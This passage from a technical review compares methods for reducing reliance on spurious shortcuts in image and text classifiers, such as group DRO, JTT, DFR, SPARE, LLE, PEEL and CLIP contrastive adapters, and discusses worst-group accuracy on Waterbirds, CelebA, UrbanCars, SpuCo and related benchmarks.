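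It is hard to say which of these settings mattered, because Idrissi and colleagues varied them all at once. Their best ERM model on Waterbirds used batches of 4 images and a penalty of 0.001, and trained for about 257 of 360 epochs. Their best on CelebA used batches of 128 and a penalty of 0.1. The five best ERM settings all scored at least 79.4% on Waterbirds and 75.4% on CelebA, so the high baseline wasn't a single lucky run.

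Just Train Twice (JTT) closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO in its original paper, but it beat ERM by only 0.6 points on average in Idrissi's comparison. It was 6.5 points better than ERM on CivilComments, 4.1 points worse on CelebA and almost equal on the other two datasets.

JTT's poor results may be partly due to how the settings were searched. Each method got 50 random draws from its possible combinations of settings. ERM on Waterbirds had 105 combinations (three learning rates, five penalties and seven batch sizes), so 50 draws covered up to about half of them. JTT adds three choices for the length of the first training run and six for how often to repeat the error set, which makes 1,890 combinations, so 50 draws covered less than 3%. Giving every method the same number of runs is a reasonable way to compare them, but it favors methods with few settings. JTT's CelebA score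 also had a standard deviation of 7.7 points.

### What the gain costs

In Sagawa's experiments, group DRO's average accuracy was 3.5 points below ERM's on Waterbirds, 2.0 below on CelebA and 1.4 below on MultiNLI. These drops are smaller than the worst-group gains of 11 to 41 points, but they are measured over many more examples.

Among 10,000 new photographs with the same mix of groups as the Waterbirds training set, about 117 would show waterbirds on land. If that is the worst group for both models, group DRO would classify about 32 more of these correctly than ERM, but it would make about 350 more mistakes overall. The better choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how common the rare group will be after deployment. If the other three groups keep their relative sizes, group DRO has higher average accuracy only when waterbirds on land make up more than about 12% of the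 photographs, ten times their share in training.

A well-tuned ERM model can also lose average accuracy. Joshi and colleagues' ERM model reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.7% on CelebA, but its average accuracy was only 83.4%. Labeling every photograph "not blond" would score 85.1%, the share of people in the training data who aren't blond. In the same experiments, Group DRO averaged 91.4%, beating ERM by 8 points on average and by 10.7 points on the worst group. Idrissi and colleagues published only worst-group accuracy, so their tables don't show whether their strong CelebA baseline had a similarly low average.

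Average accuracy isn't the only thing that can fall. Yang and colleagues' trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision is another example.

### More classes and more groups

Waterbirds and CelebA have two classes and four groups each. Joshi and colleagues added three datasets with more of one or both:

- UrbanCars, an existing dataset, has two classes, eight groups and more than one spurious attribute.
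- SpuCoAnimals has photographs from ImageNet in four classes: landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. Each class has a typical background, such as furniture and floors for small dogs, and the typical background is 20 times as common as the other one.
- SpuCoSun reverses the roles in Waterbirds. The task is to recognize one of four kinds of place, and the spurious attribute is an object that an image generator added, such as sports equipment in recreational places. The usual object appears in 98.5% of each class's training images, and each of the other three in 0.5%.

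For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, reran the best three with three random seeds, and used group-labeled validation data for selection. In total, they trained more than 5,000 models.

SPARE trains a network briefly, clusters its outputs within each class, and then samples the clusters equally often, without needing group labels for the training data. Progressive data expansion (PDE), which does need those labels, begins training on a small group-balanced set and then adds the remaining data in small random portions, so that the network starts learning the core features before the shortcut becomes predictive.

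The table shows worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | SpuCoAnimals | SpuCoSun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.1; 97.8 | 78.7; 83.4 | 56.8; 96.4 | 39.0; 75.8 | 29.3; 96.0 |
| JTT | 83.1; 90.6 | 81.5; 88.1 | 68.3; 91.9 | 57.4; 83.6 | 55.8; 88.8 |
| SPARE | 91.6; 96.2 | 86.5; 89.8 | 80.5; 90.3 | 61.6; 76.5 | 62.2; 80.3 |
| EIIL | 83.5; 94.2 | 78.9; 86.9 | 78.9; 90.2 | 64.9; 77.3 | 65.9; 76.1 |
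| SSA | 85.1; 96.7 | 89.4; 91.2 | 78.7; 93.4 | 64.4; 75.5 | 68.7; 83.9 |
| DFR | 90.6; 93.4 | 89.1; 91.3 | 81.9; 92.5 | 66.5; 80.0 | 67.3; 79.9 |
| Group balancing | 88.1; 95.5 | 88.6; 91.1 | 82.7; 92.8 | 69.9; 79.1 | 69.9; 79.1 |
| Group DRO | 85.7; 94.3 | 89.4; 91.4 | 78.9; 92.7 | 67.1; 75.1 | 65.5; 78.2 |
| PDE | 90.3; 92.4 | 91.0; 92.0 | 84.3; 92.2 | 70.1; 78.7 | 67.6; 77.7 |

The gains over ERM are much larger on the three added datasets than on the two standard benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA. Group DRO gains 5.6 points on Waterbirds and 36.2 on SpuCoSun. JTT gains about 3 points on each standard benchmark and 26.5 on SpuCoSun. The small gains in Idrissi's comparison therefore seem partly specific to Waterbirds and CelebA, where careful tuning can close most of the gap between ERM and the robust methods, which it did not do on the three added datasets.

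The final accuracies are much lower, though. No method got above about 70% on the worst group of SpuCoAnimals or SpuCoSun, and on SpuCoSun group balancing gave up 17 points of average accuracy to get there. (Its scores on these two datasets are identical to the decimal, so one pair may be a copying error.)

Joshi and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the number of groups. They describe the gap between average and worst-group accuracy as growing almost linearly with that number. Across the eight methods other than ERM in their table, the gap averages 6.9 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA, about 13 on both eight-group datasets and 15 on SpuCoSun, so most of the growth comes between four and eight groups. They also found that group DRO gave very different weights to minority groups of the same size within one class of SpuCoSun, which can't happen on Waterbirds because it has one minority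 group per class. They suspect that this uneven weighting makes the network overfit to one of the groups.

Part of the gap is probably statistical, because the minimum over many groups tends to be lower than the minimum over a few, even when the model is equally accurate on every group. SpuCoSun has 12 minority groups with about 250 test images each. If a model's true accuracy were 75% on all of them, the measured accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, and the lowest of the 12 would be around 70.5% on average.

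The datasets also differ in more than their number of groups. SpuCoSun has a stronger shortcut than Waterbirds, and the networks trained on it started from CLIP weights instead of ImageNet weights. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a controlled comparison is impossible, because adding classes or groups always changes other properties of the data.

They similarly claim that raising worst-group accuracy lowers average accuracy when there are four classes instead of two. The evidence in the table is weak. On SpuCoAnimals, the correlation between the two accuracies across the eight methods is only about −0.4, and it becomes positive when JTT is left out.

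### When the shortcut is slower to learn

In one properly controlled experiment, they made a second version of SpuCoSun with the same places but only one kind of object per class, for example only golf balls instead of basketballs, golf balls and tennis balls. A network learns the less varied objects faster, but it learns the objects in both versions faster than the kind of place.

ERM scored lower on its worst group with the faster shortcut (21.9%) than with the slower one (29.3%). Two of the three methods that infer groups scored higher with the faster shortcut. JTT scored 63.5% with the fast shortcut and 55.8% with the slow one, and SPARE scored 66.3% and 62.2%. The third, EIIL, scored slightly lower with the fast shortcut, at 64.4% against 65.9%. On average, these three methods matched the three that use training group labels when the shortcut was fast, and scored about 6 points lower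 when it was slow.

Joshi and colleagues found that the inference methods put more minority examples into majority groups in the slow version. This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' results on artificial data, where JTT's error set identified minority examples poorly unless the shortcut was much simpler than the core feature.

Tuning these methods also takes more compute. Every combination of settings for finding the groups has to be tried with every combination for the second training run, and Joshi and colleagues estimate that model selection therefore takes about 100 times as much compute as for other methods. They suggest scoring the inferred groups directly against group-labeled validation data, without training the second model. That score correlated well with final worst-group accuracy, though less so for SPARE.

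### Do the benchmarks agree on the best method?

The gains hold only partly beyond the standard benchmarks. SPARE ranks first of the eight methods on Waterbirds, sixth on CelebA, and seventh on both SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun, so a developer who chose it for its Waterbirds score would have had one of the weakest methods for the harder datasets. The rank correlation between Waterbirds and SpuCoSun is about 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Between the two eight-group datasets, SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun, it is about 0.8. These figures are rough because there are only eight methods and the differences between them are often within the noise.

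Some methods rank similarly across the benchmarks. On every one, JTT is last or next to last, PDE is in the top three, and DFR is between second and fourth.

They also mostly agree that group DRO isn't worth its extra complexity on images. Group balancing beat it by 2 to 4 points on four of the five datasets. Joshi and colleagues write that group balancing did better on all five, but group DRO was 0.8 points ahead on CelebA. They tested only images, so their comparison leaves out MultiNLI, where group DRO's advantage is largest.

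### With eight minority images

The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 training images and many more validation images. In medical datasets, the smallest group can have far fewer. Delzer and Bender tested correction methods under those conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026).

Four of the five datasets have 800 training images and 200 validation images each. They are synthetic squares whose background brightness is spuriously correlated with the label, CelebA faces with a watermark whose opacity correlates with smiling, CelebA hair color with gender as the shortcut, and Camelyon17 tissue samples whose color differs between two hospitals. In the "symmetric" version of each, the spurious attribute agrees with the label in 98% of each class, which leaves each class a minority group of eight training images and two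 validation images. In the "asymmetric" version, one class is evenly split and only the other has a minority group, of the same size. The fifth dataset consists of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, used unaltered, in which a follicle's size naturally correlates with its stage of growth.

They trained a small ResNet-18 from random weights with ERM on each dataset, and then applied every method to the same finished network. Besides DFR and group DRO, they tested three methods that build on tools for explaining a network's decisions:

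- P-ClArC estimates the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the spurious attribute, and removes that component from every example.
- RR-ClArC uses the same direction but leaves the features in place. It retrains the network with an added penalty, (∇s · v)², where v is the direction and ∇s the gradient of the network's score with respect to the features. The penalty is zero when moving along v doesn't change the score.
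- CFKD, the method that asks a teacher to judge edited images, adds the edits that the teacher rejects to the training data with their original labels. A watermark edit that fools the network thus becomes a new minority example.

The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent, with true group labels given to the methods that need them. The last row gives average group accuracy, which weights each group equally, over all nine datasets.

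| Dataset | ERM | CFKD | RR-ClArC | Group DRO | P-ClArC | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 58.8 | 63.0 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 42.7 | 14.3 | 1.5 |
| Hair color, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
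| Hair color, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Mean, worst group | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 48.4 | 47.9 | 35.8 |
| Mean, average of groups | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 68.8 |

DFR still helps here by 14 points on average and group DRO by 26, but their results vary a lot and are far below what they reach on the standard benchmarks. On hair color, they made almost no difference, although both work well with the full CelebA data.

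CFKD has the best averages, but its advantage is hard to interpret because its teacher was a network that Delzer and Bender had trained on a version of the data with groups of equal size. A developer with such data could also have used it for DFR or group balancing. Delzer and Bender argue that a human expert would replace the teacher in practice, which is plausible for hair color but less certain for subtle medical images. Bender also helped develop CFKD.

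The two older methods were tested in conditions they were not designed for. DFR had no held-out data, only 32 balanced images from the training set, and in most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, which left almost no loss to learn from. DFR did best on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group and the network still got 18% of them wrong. Group DRO started from a network that had usually already fitted its training data, instead of training from the beginning. Delzer and Bender wanted every method to correct the same network, and acknowledge that this probably made DFR less effective. The table is therefore better evidence about repairing a finished network with very little data than about which method is best in general.

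With only two validation images per minority group, choosing between models is also nearly impossible. A model that classifies half of a minority group correctly has a one in four chance of getting both images right, and a single image changes the average group accuracy by 12.5 points. On the asymmetric hair-color data, Delzer and Bender applied P-ClArC near the input because that gave the best validation score, but applying it in the middle of the network gave the best test accuracy.

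The experiment was repeated with groups inferred by SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each decision. This took much manual work and gave usable labels for five of the nine datasets. On hair color, SpRAy often grouped the photographs by background color instead of gender, and on Camelyon17 it picked out images with a black bar across them. On the symmetric smiling data, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with true labels and 40.8% with SpRAy's, even though only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one of the minority groups belonged there. Worse labels should not help, so differences of this size between single results may be due to chance.

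Errors in the benchmarks' labels add to the uncertainty. Delzer and Bender point out that CelebA's attribute labels are known to be inconsistent and partly wrong. Some of the men labeled blond whom a model "misclassifies" may not be blond, and such errors matter most in a group with few test images.

### The best scores of 2026

Of the methods from 2026 described so far, ProME has the highest worst-group accuracies on the two standard image benchmarks, 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA. Group DRO scored 1.7 and 0.4 points lower in 2019, and DFR scored 0.2 and 1.0 points lower in 2022.

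Weak baselines are still common. On Waterbirds, Kumar's 2026 paper compares its method with an ERM model that has 57.3% worst-group accuracy, lower than the 63.7% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for ERM in 2019. SAGE, an image-generation method from Luo and colleagues, gains 16.3 points on Waterbirds and 41.1 on CelebA over their own ERM models. The gains would be 4.0 and 6.0 points over Idrissi's ERM models, although those were tuned with group labels, which SAGE does not use.

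Many tables also mix new results with old ones. Garg and colleagues, for example, took their EIIL scores from earlier papers that used different ERM models, settings and numbers of tuning runs. A new method can then beat an older one partly because it was tuned more thoroughly.

The choice of network also affects the scores. In 2022, ERM followed by DFR on ConvNeXt Large, instead of the usual ResNet50, had already beaten ProME's scores on both datasets.

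## What happens when the data contain more than one shortcut?

Waterbirds has one misleading cue, which is labeled, but ordinary photographs contain many, and developers rarely have labels for all of them. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that when a method suppressed one shortcut, the model often got worse on images where a different shortcut fails.

### UrbanCars and the ImageNet watermark

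UrbanCars is an artificial dataset of cars pasted onto backgrounds, with a smaller object pasted beside each car. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs. Country backgrounds are forest, field and desert roads, and country objects are cows, horses and sheep.

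In training, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other. Of the 4,000 training images in each class, about 3,610 have a matching background and object, 190 have an unusual background but a matching object, 190 have a matching background but an unusual object, and 10 have an unusual background and object. In the test set of 500 images, all eight combinations of car class, background and object are equally common.

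Worst-group accuracy usually reflects only the images where both the background and the object are unusual, so Li and colleagues also measured accuracy when only one is. They report each result as a gap from average accuracy, which is weighted by each group's share of the training data. Adding the gaps back to the average gives ERM an accuracy of 82.3% when only the background is unusual, 86.4% when only the object is, and 28.4% when both are. Accuracy is therefore 11 to 15 points below average with one misleading cue and 69 points below with two.

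They also found a natural shortcut in ImageNet. Many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory, but no carton in the validation set has one. When they put a transparent watermark on every validation image, a ResNet50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Together with existing tests for texture and background, this test let them track three shortcuts in one network.

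### Labels for one shortcut or for both

The next table gives test accuracy on UrbanCars in percent, calculated from the published gaps. Each method used the listed labels for training and model selection. Domain-independent training fits a separate classifier on shared features for each value of the spurious attribute.

| Method | Shortcut labels | Average | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
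|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Both, for selection only | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Group subsampling | Both | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Domain-independent | Both | 89.0 | 86.8 | 88.0 | 89.4 |
| DFR | Both | 89.7 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 44.5 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group subsampling | Background | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
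| Domain-independent | Background | 94.7 | 96.9 | 67.7 | 69.5 |
| DFR | Background | 97.4 | 87.6 | 83.8 | 38.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Group subsampling | Object | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Domain-independent | Object | 94.2 | 58.1 | 97.0 | 58.4 |
| DFR | Object | 97.4 | 78.3 | 88.8 | 32.5 |

With labels for one cue, every method did better than ERM on images where that cue was unusual and worse on images where the other cue was unusual. Balancing the objects by subsampling caused the largest drop, cutting accuracy on cars with an unusual background from 82.3% to 32.9%. But accuracy on images with two unusual cues rose in every run, so all of these runs would have looked like improvements if only worst-group accuracy had been reported.

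Labels for both cues mostly solve the problem, but using them lowers average accuracy somewhat. Group subsampling loses the most accuracy because the smallest of the eight groups has about 10 images, which leaves only about 80 of the 8,000 for training.

DFR changed the least in either direction, probably because Li and colleagues refitted the last layer on a balanced sample of the training images, which the network had already seen. Joshi and colleagues reported 81.9% for DFR on the worst group of UrbanCars, so last-layer retraining can do better than the 44.5% here.

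### Why balancing one attribute does not balance the other

If a class has 1,000 examples and two spurious attributes, background and object, that each independently match the label 95% of the time, then 50 examples have an unusual background, 50 have an unusual object, and on average 2.5 have both.

Suppose a developer has labels only for the background. Subsampling keeps the 50 examples with an unusual background and 50 of the others. The background is now uninformative, but the object still agrees with the label in 95 of the remaining 100 examples. Only 5 examples now contradict the object shortcut, down from 50.

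Upweighting keeps every example but has a similar effect. Each of the 50 unusual examples needs a weight of 19 for the two backgrounds to count equally.

| Examples with an unusual object | Number | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 47.5 | 1 | 47.5 |
| Unusual background | 2.5 | 19 | 47.5 |

Two or three examples carry half of the weight against the object shortcut. A common way to compute the effective sample size is to divide the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. This gives 95² / 950, or about 9.5 equally weighted examples instead of 50. A large network can easily memorize that few examples.

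On UrbanCars, subsampling by one cue keeps about 800 images, and the number that contradict the other cue falls from 400 to about 40.

### When the groups run out of examples

Labeling every attribute works only if the groups contain examples. With k two-valued attributes and C classes there are C · 2ᵏ groups, so 2 classes and 10 attributes make 2,048. As attributes are added, the rarest groups shrink faster than the average group. If each attribute independently agrees with the label 95% of the time within a class, a class of n examples has on average n · 0.05ᵏ examples in which every attribute disagrees with the label.

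| Shortcuts | Groups, two classes | Rarest group, 4,000 examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 200 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.025 |

With three shortcuts, the rarest group would be empty about 60% of the time, and no weighting can help a group with no examples. With four, a developer would need 1.6 million examples per class to expect ten in the rarest group.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) tested many attributes at once in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*. In their Biased MNIST dataset, a handwritten digit appears in a grid with seven potentially misleading cues, including the digit's color and position, the background color, the texture, and distracting shapes. Each cue takes the value typical of the digit in 70% of training images. Because each cue has ten possible values, each labeled cue multiplies the number of groups by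 ten.

A standard network scored 42.0% on test images where the cues were unrelated to the digit. When the researchers labeled one cue at a time, group DRO averaged 27.2% and upweighting 30.1%. Both methods relied less on the labeled cue but still relied on the unlabeled ones. With more cues labeled, group DRO got worse, and none of the methods that use such labels beat the standard network. On a dataset of questions about images, standard training scored 44.8%, while group DRO scored 46.9% with 2 groups and 19.4% with 133,328 groups.

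These results may understate how well group DRO can perform, because it depends on strong regularization. Shrestha and colleagues included a strong penalty in their search, but on Biased MNIST a very weak one worked best for every method. They take this as a sign that the methods were exploiting the easier cues.

### Why inferred groups miss a shortcut

Methods that infer groups don't need a list of shortcuts, but many of them produce only one split of the data. If the first model on UrbanCars used only the background, it would misclassify the 200 of 4,000 training images in each class that have an unusual background. Of these, 190 have a usual object and 10 have an unusual one. The 3,800 correctly classified images would include 3,610 with a usual object and 190 with an unusual one. The object would agree with the label 95% of the time in both parts, so upweighting the errors would not weaken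 the object shortcut.

Real networks come close to this. On the balanced validation images, an ERM model's predictions after one epoch matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%, where chance is 50%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. So the shortcut that an inference method finds depends on when the first model stops training. The next table shows this with accuracies in percent, calculated from the gaps that Li and colleagues report.

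| Method | First model trained for | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | (none) | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 1 epoch | 87.8 | 82.6 | 55.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 2 epochs | 71.3 | 89.3 | 42.5 |
| EIIL | 1 epoch | 91.3 | 70.8 | 50.6 |
| EIIL | 2 epochs | 74.0 | 88.7 | 45.9 |
| Learning from Failure | (trained alongside) | 85.6 | 78.8 | 34.0 |

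After one epoch, Just Train Twice and EIIL relied less on the background but lost accuracy on unusual objects. After two, the pattern reversed. With 40 to 60 epochs, the usual range on Waterbirds, Just Train Twice barely differed from ERM. Li and colleagues also gave Learning from Failure a second biased network, hoping each would find a different shortcut, but this version did slightly worse than ERM on all three gaps.

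*Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) reports that on digits with two misleading colors, Learning from Failure found only the more salient one, while DebiAN, the method the paper introduces, found both colors early in training. On UrbanCars, though, DebiAN's accuracy on images with one or two unusual cues was only 0.6 to 1.1 points above ERM's.

Using more than two pseudo-groups per class can help. SPARE, a clustering method from *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), can separate several combinations of cues. In a comparison by *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024), it reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on UrbanCars, against 75.2% for group DRO with labels for both shortcuts. CoBalT, from *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024),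 discovers recurring concepts in images and reached 80.0% on the same dataset. So group inference can sometimes work even when the second shortcut is unlabeled. Both 2024 papers list an ERM baseline of 28.4%, which is the accuracy Li and colleagues measured when both cues are unusual. Joshi and colleagues, however, got 56.8% from a tuned ERM model.

### Does reliance on the other cue grow, or does it become visible?

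A larger gap on one shortcut does not prove that the model relies on it more. In a model trained with ERM, a usual background can compensate for an unusual object. If training removes the background's influence, the object's influence may stay the same but cause more errors.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works this out for a linear classifier. In the simplest version, the data are unlimited and the cues are independent given the label. Logistic regression then adds up one term per cue,

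ln(r / (1 − r))

where r is the share of training examples in which the cue points to the correct label. The term counts in favor of the correct answer when the cue points to it, and against it otherwise.

Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time and each shortcut 95%. The core feature's term is then 2.2, and each shortcut's is 2.9. The table shows the total for examples whose core feature is right, where a positive total means a correct answer.

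| Example | ERM | After removing the background's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues usual | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Only background unusual | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Only object unusual | 2.2 | −0.7 |
| Both unusual | −3.7 | −0.7 |

Examples with only an unusual object go from right to wrong, even though the model relies on the object exactly as much as before (its term is 2.9 in both columns). The lowest total rises from −3.7 to −0.7. Alavi proves that in this model, neutralizing another shortcut in training can never lower worst-group accuracy, even if some groups get worse.

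In experiments on deep networks, correcting one shortcut usually lowers accuracy on examples where only another shortcut is misleading. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut and trained on images edited to break the label's link with the background, the watermark, or both. Neutralizing the background lowered accuracy on birds with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Neutralizing the watermark lowered accuracy on birds with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with ERM, 93.4% after neutralizing the background, 85.8% after neutralizing the watermark, and 98.2% after neutralizing both. In photographs of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts, 97.6% of the significant changes in group accuracy were in the predicted direction.

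The same reasoning gives a rough test for UrbanCars. If the scores in every group follow bell curves with the same spread, then after a method removes one cue, its accuracy on images where the other cue is unusual should fall between ERM's accuracy on images with one unusual cue and on images with two. Converting those two ERM accuracies to z-scores and taking the midpoint predicts 60% on unusual objects after a method removes the background cue, and 57% on unusual backgrounds after it removes the object cue. Domain-independent training scored 68% and 58%, and subsampling scored 56% and 33%.

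Most of these losses seem to come from shortcuts the model already relied on. But the 33% is much lower than predicted, so in that case the model probably came to rely more on the background, or learned less about cars from the remaining 800 images. The drop in counterexamples from 400 to 40 could cause either. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) had already shown that removing one spurious feature can make an overparameterized model more susceptible to others. The linear result for unlimited data doesn't rule this out.

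Some of the reported growth is too small to interpret. Li and colleagues mark any gap larger than ERM's as amplification. On UrbanCars, that includes a change from 15.3 to 15.8 points, measured on about 125 images. On ImageNet, training on images with altered textures increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images. The explanation for the increase is still plausible, because altering an image's texture leaves the watermark's shape intact and can make it stand out more.

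The effect also depends on how the cues relate to each other. In UrbanCars they are independent given the label, which is rarely true of natural attributes. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) used group DRO to balance one attribute, whether a person is male, and measured worst-group accuracy for several others. Group DRO improved on ERM for all of them, plausibly because the attributes are correlated and balancing one partly balances the rest. Similarly, lipstick could serve as a proxy for gender in the CelebA experiment by Sagawa and colleagues.

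### Correcting several shortcuts at once

Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble (LLE), requires the developer to know which kinds of shortcut exist but not which images contain them. For each kind, it creates altered training images that break the correlation. On UrbanCars, it pastes the car and object onto a background from the other class, or replaces the object with one from the other class.

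Training a single classifier on all the altered images can fail because a change that corrects one shortcut may strengthen another. LLE therefore trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration and one for the original images, on top of shared features. Another small classifier estimates which kind of alteration an image resembles, and its probabilities weight the outputs:

score(x) = Σ_d P(d | x) · score_d(x)

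where d runs over the kinds of alteration and "original". This classifier's gradient does not reach the shared features, so learning to recognize alterations cannot teach the network more about the shortcuts.

LLE's average accuracy on UrbanCars was 96.7%. Its accuracy was 94.6% on images where only the background was unusual, 94.0% where only the object was, and 90.8% where both were. When the features were frozen and only the last layers were trained, accuracy on images where both were unusual was 54.0%, so most of the gain came from changing the features.

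On ImageNet, LLE trained only last layers and improved on ERM for all three shortcuts (watermark, texture and background). The watermark lowered overall accuracy by 6.2 points with LLE, compared with 25.4 with ERM, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.1 points. A single last layer did nearly as well as the ensemble on the watermark (a 6.7-point drop) but worse on the background test and one of the two texture tests. Weighting all the last layers equally did much worse on the watermark, with a drop of 17.8 points.

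LLE cannot correct a shortcut nobody has listed. On UrbanCars, it also uses exact outlines of the cars and objects, which a developer with ordinary photographs would have to produce.

Alavi's method, PEEL, also tries to find the shortcuts. It applies candidate edits to images, measures how much each edit changes the model's score, and retrains on edited images until no remaining edit changes the score more than an irrelevant edit does. With exact edits, it reached 94.1% accuracy on the worst group of UrbanCars, compared with 86.9% for DFR and 80.5% for group DRO with group labels. With edits made by an image generator, a version that proposes edits from the model's mistakes reached only 72.0%. On the datasets where it was possible to check, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits had actually changed the background.

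Another risk is that edits accidentally change the core feature. In the linear model, if the core feature is right 99% of the time and an uncorrected shortcut is right 95% of the time, the classifier fails once about 4% of the edits change the core feature. If every shortcut is corrected, it fails only once 50% do. On Waterbirds with the watermark uncorrected, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits were wrong in this way.

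Correcting some shortcuts also doesn't protect against the rest. When Alavi trained on images with eight shortcuts and neutralized four, accuracy fell by 42 points on groups where only the other four were misleading. Alavi discloses that AI tools helped develop the theory, draft the proofs and run the experiments, and that a model-based review checked the proofs, so independent replication would be especially useful.

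A wrong guess about the shortcuts can be worse than no correction. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested methods that ask a language model which attribute to remove. On UrbanCars, all of them had lower accuracy than an uncorrected linear classifier, both on average and on the worst combination of cues.

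## Do these methods work on large pretrained models?

Most results so far come from a ResNet50 or BERT that researchers retrained in full, sometimes twice. Retraining a much larger model can be too expensive, and some companies give outsiders access only to a model's outputs. Researchers therefore often freeze the large model and train something small on top of it. For language models, they also reweight parts of the training data.

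### Zero-shot classifiers also have a worst group

CLIP's image and text encoders turn photographs and sentences into vectors in the same space. In zero-shot classification, a developer writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and the predicted class is the one whose text vector is closest in direction to the image vector. This uses no Waterbirds training images, so the model cannot learn the 95% correlation from that dataset.

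The classifier can still fail on some groups. In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré (2022) tested 11 pretrained models on 9 benchmarks and found gaps of up to 80.7 points between average and worst-group accuracy. They explain that the model places images of the same class but different groups far apart, so some groups are far from the text vector of their own class.

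The obvious remedy is to train a small classifier on the frozen image vectors. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained this way. An adapter is a small network with one narrow hidden layer that transforms each image vector before it is compared with the text vectors. The table shows worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in percent, for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The groups in Living-17 are species within a broader class, such as gibbons and gorillas among the apes. The groups in CIFAR-10.02 are its two source datasets.

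| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.6; 92.2 | 74.0; 81.9 | 6.0; 86.7 | 39.1; 69.9 |
| Linear probe, ERM | 7.9; 93.5 | 11.9; 94.7 | 53.3; 90.8 | 51.3; 77.7 |
| Adapter, ERM | 60.8; 96.0 | 36.1; 94.2 | 70.7; 94.0 | 68.8; 86.0 |
| DFR on inferred groups, upsampled | 51.3; 92.4 | 89.6; 91.8 | 44.0; 86.4 | 38.5; 77.9 |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7; 89.4 | 90.0; 90.7 | 62.0; 90.9 | 60.7; 80.9 |

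On CelebA, the linear probe raised average accuracy by 13 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 62. On Living-17, where the groups are similar in size, both kinds of ERM training helped a great deal.

### Contrastive adapters

Zhang and Ré's contrastive adapter uses the same idea as Correct-N-Contrast, but with CLIP's zero-shot mistakes instead of the mistakes of a first trained model. Each anchor is an image that the zero-shot classifier misclassified. Its positives are images of the same class that were classified correctly, and its negatives are the most similar images from other classes. Training also uses a cross-entropy loss on batches with equal numbers of zero-shot successes and failures. The adapter has 263,424 parameters, about 1% as many as a ResNet-50.

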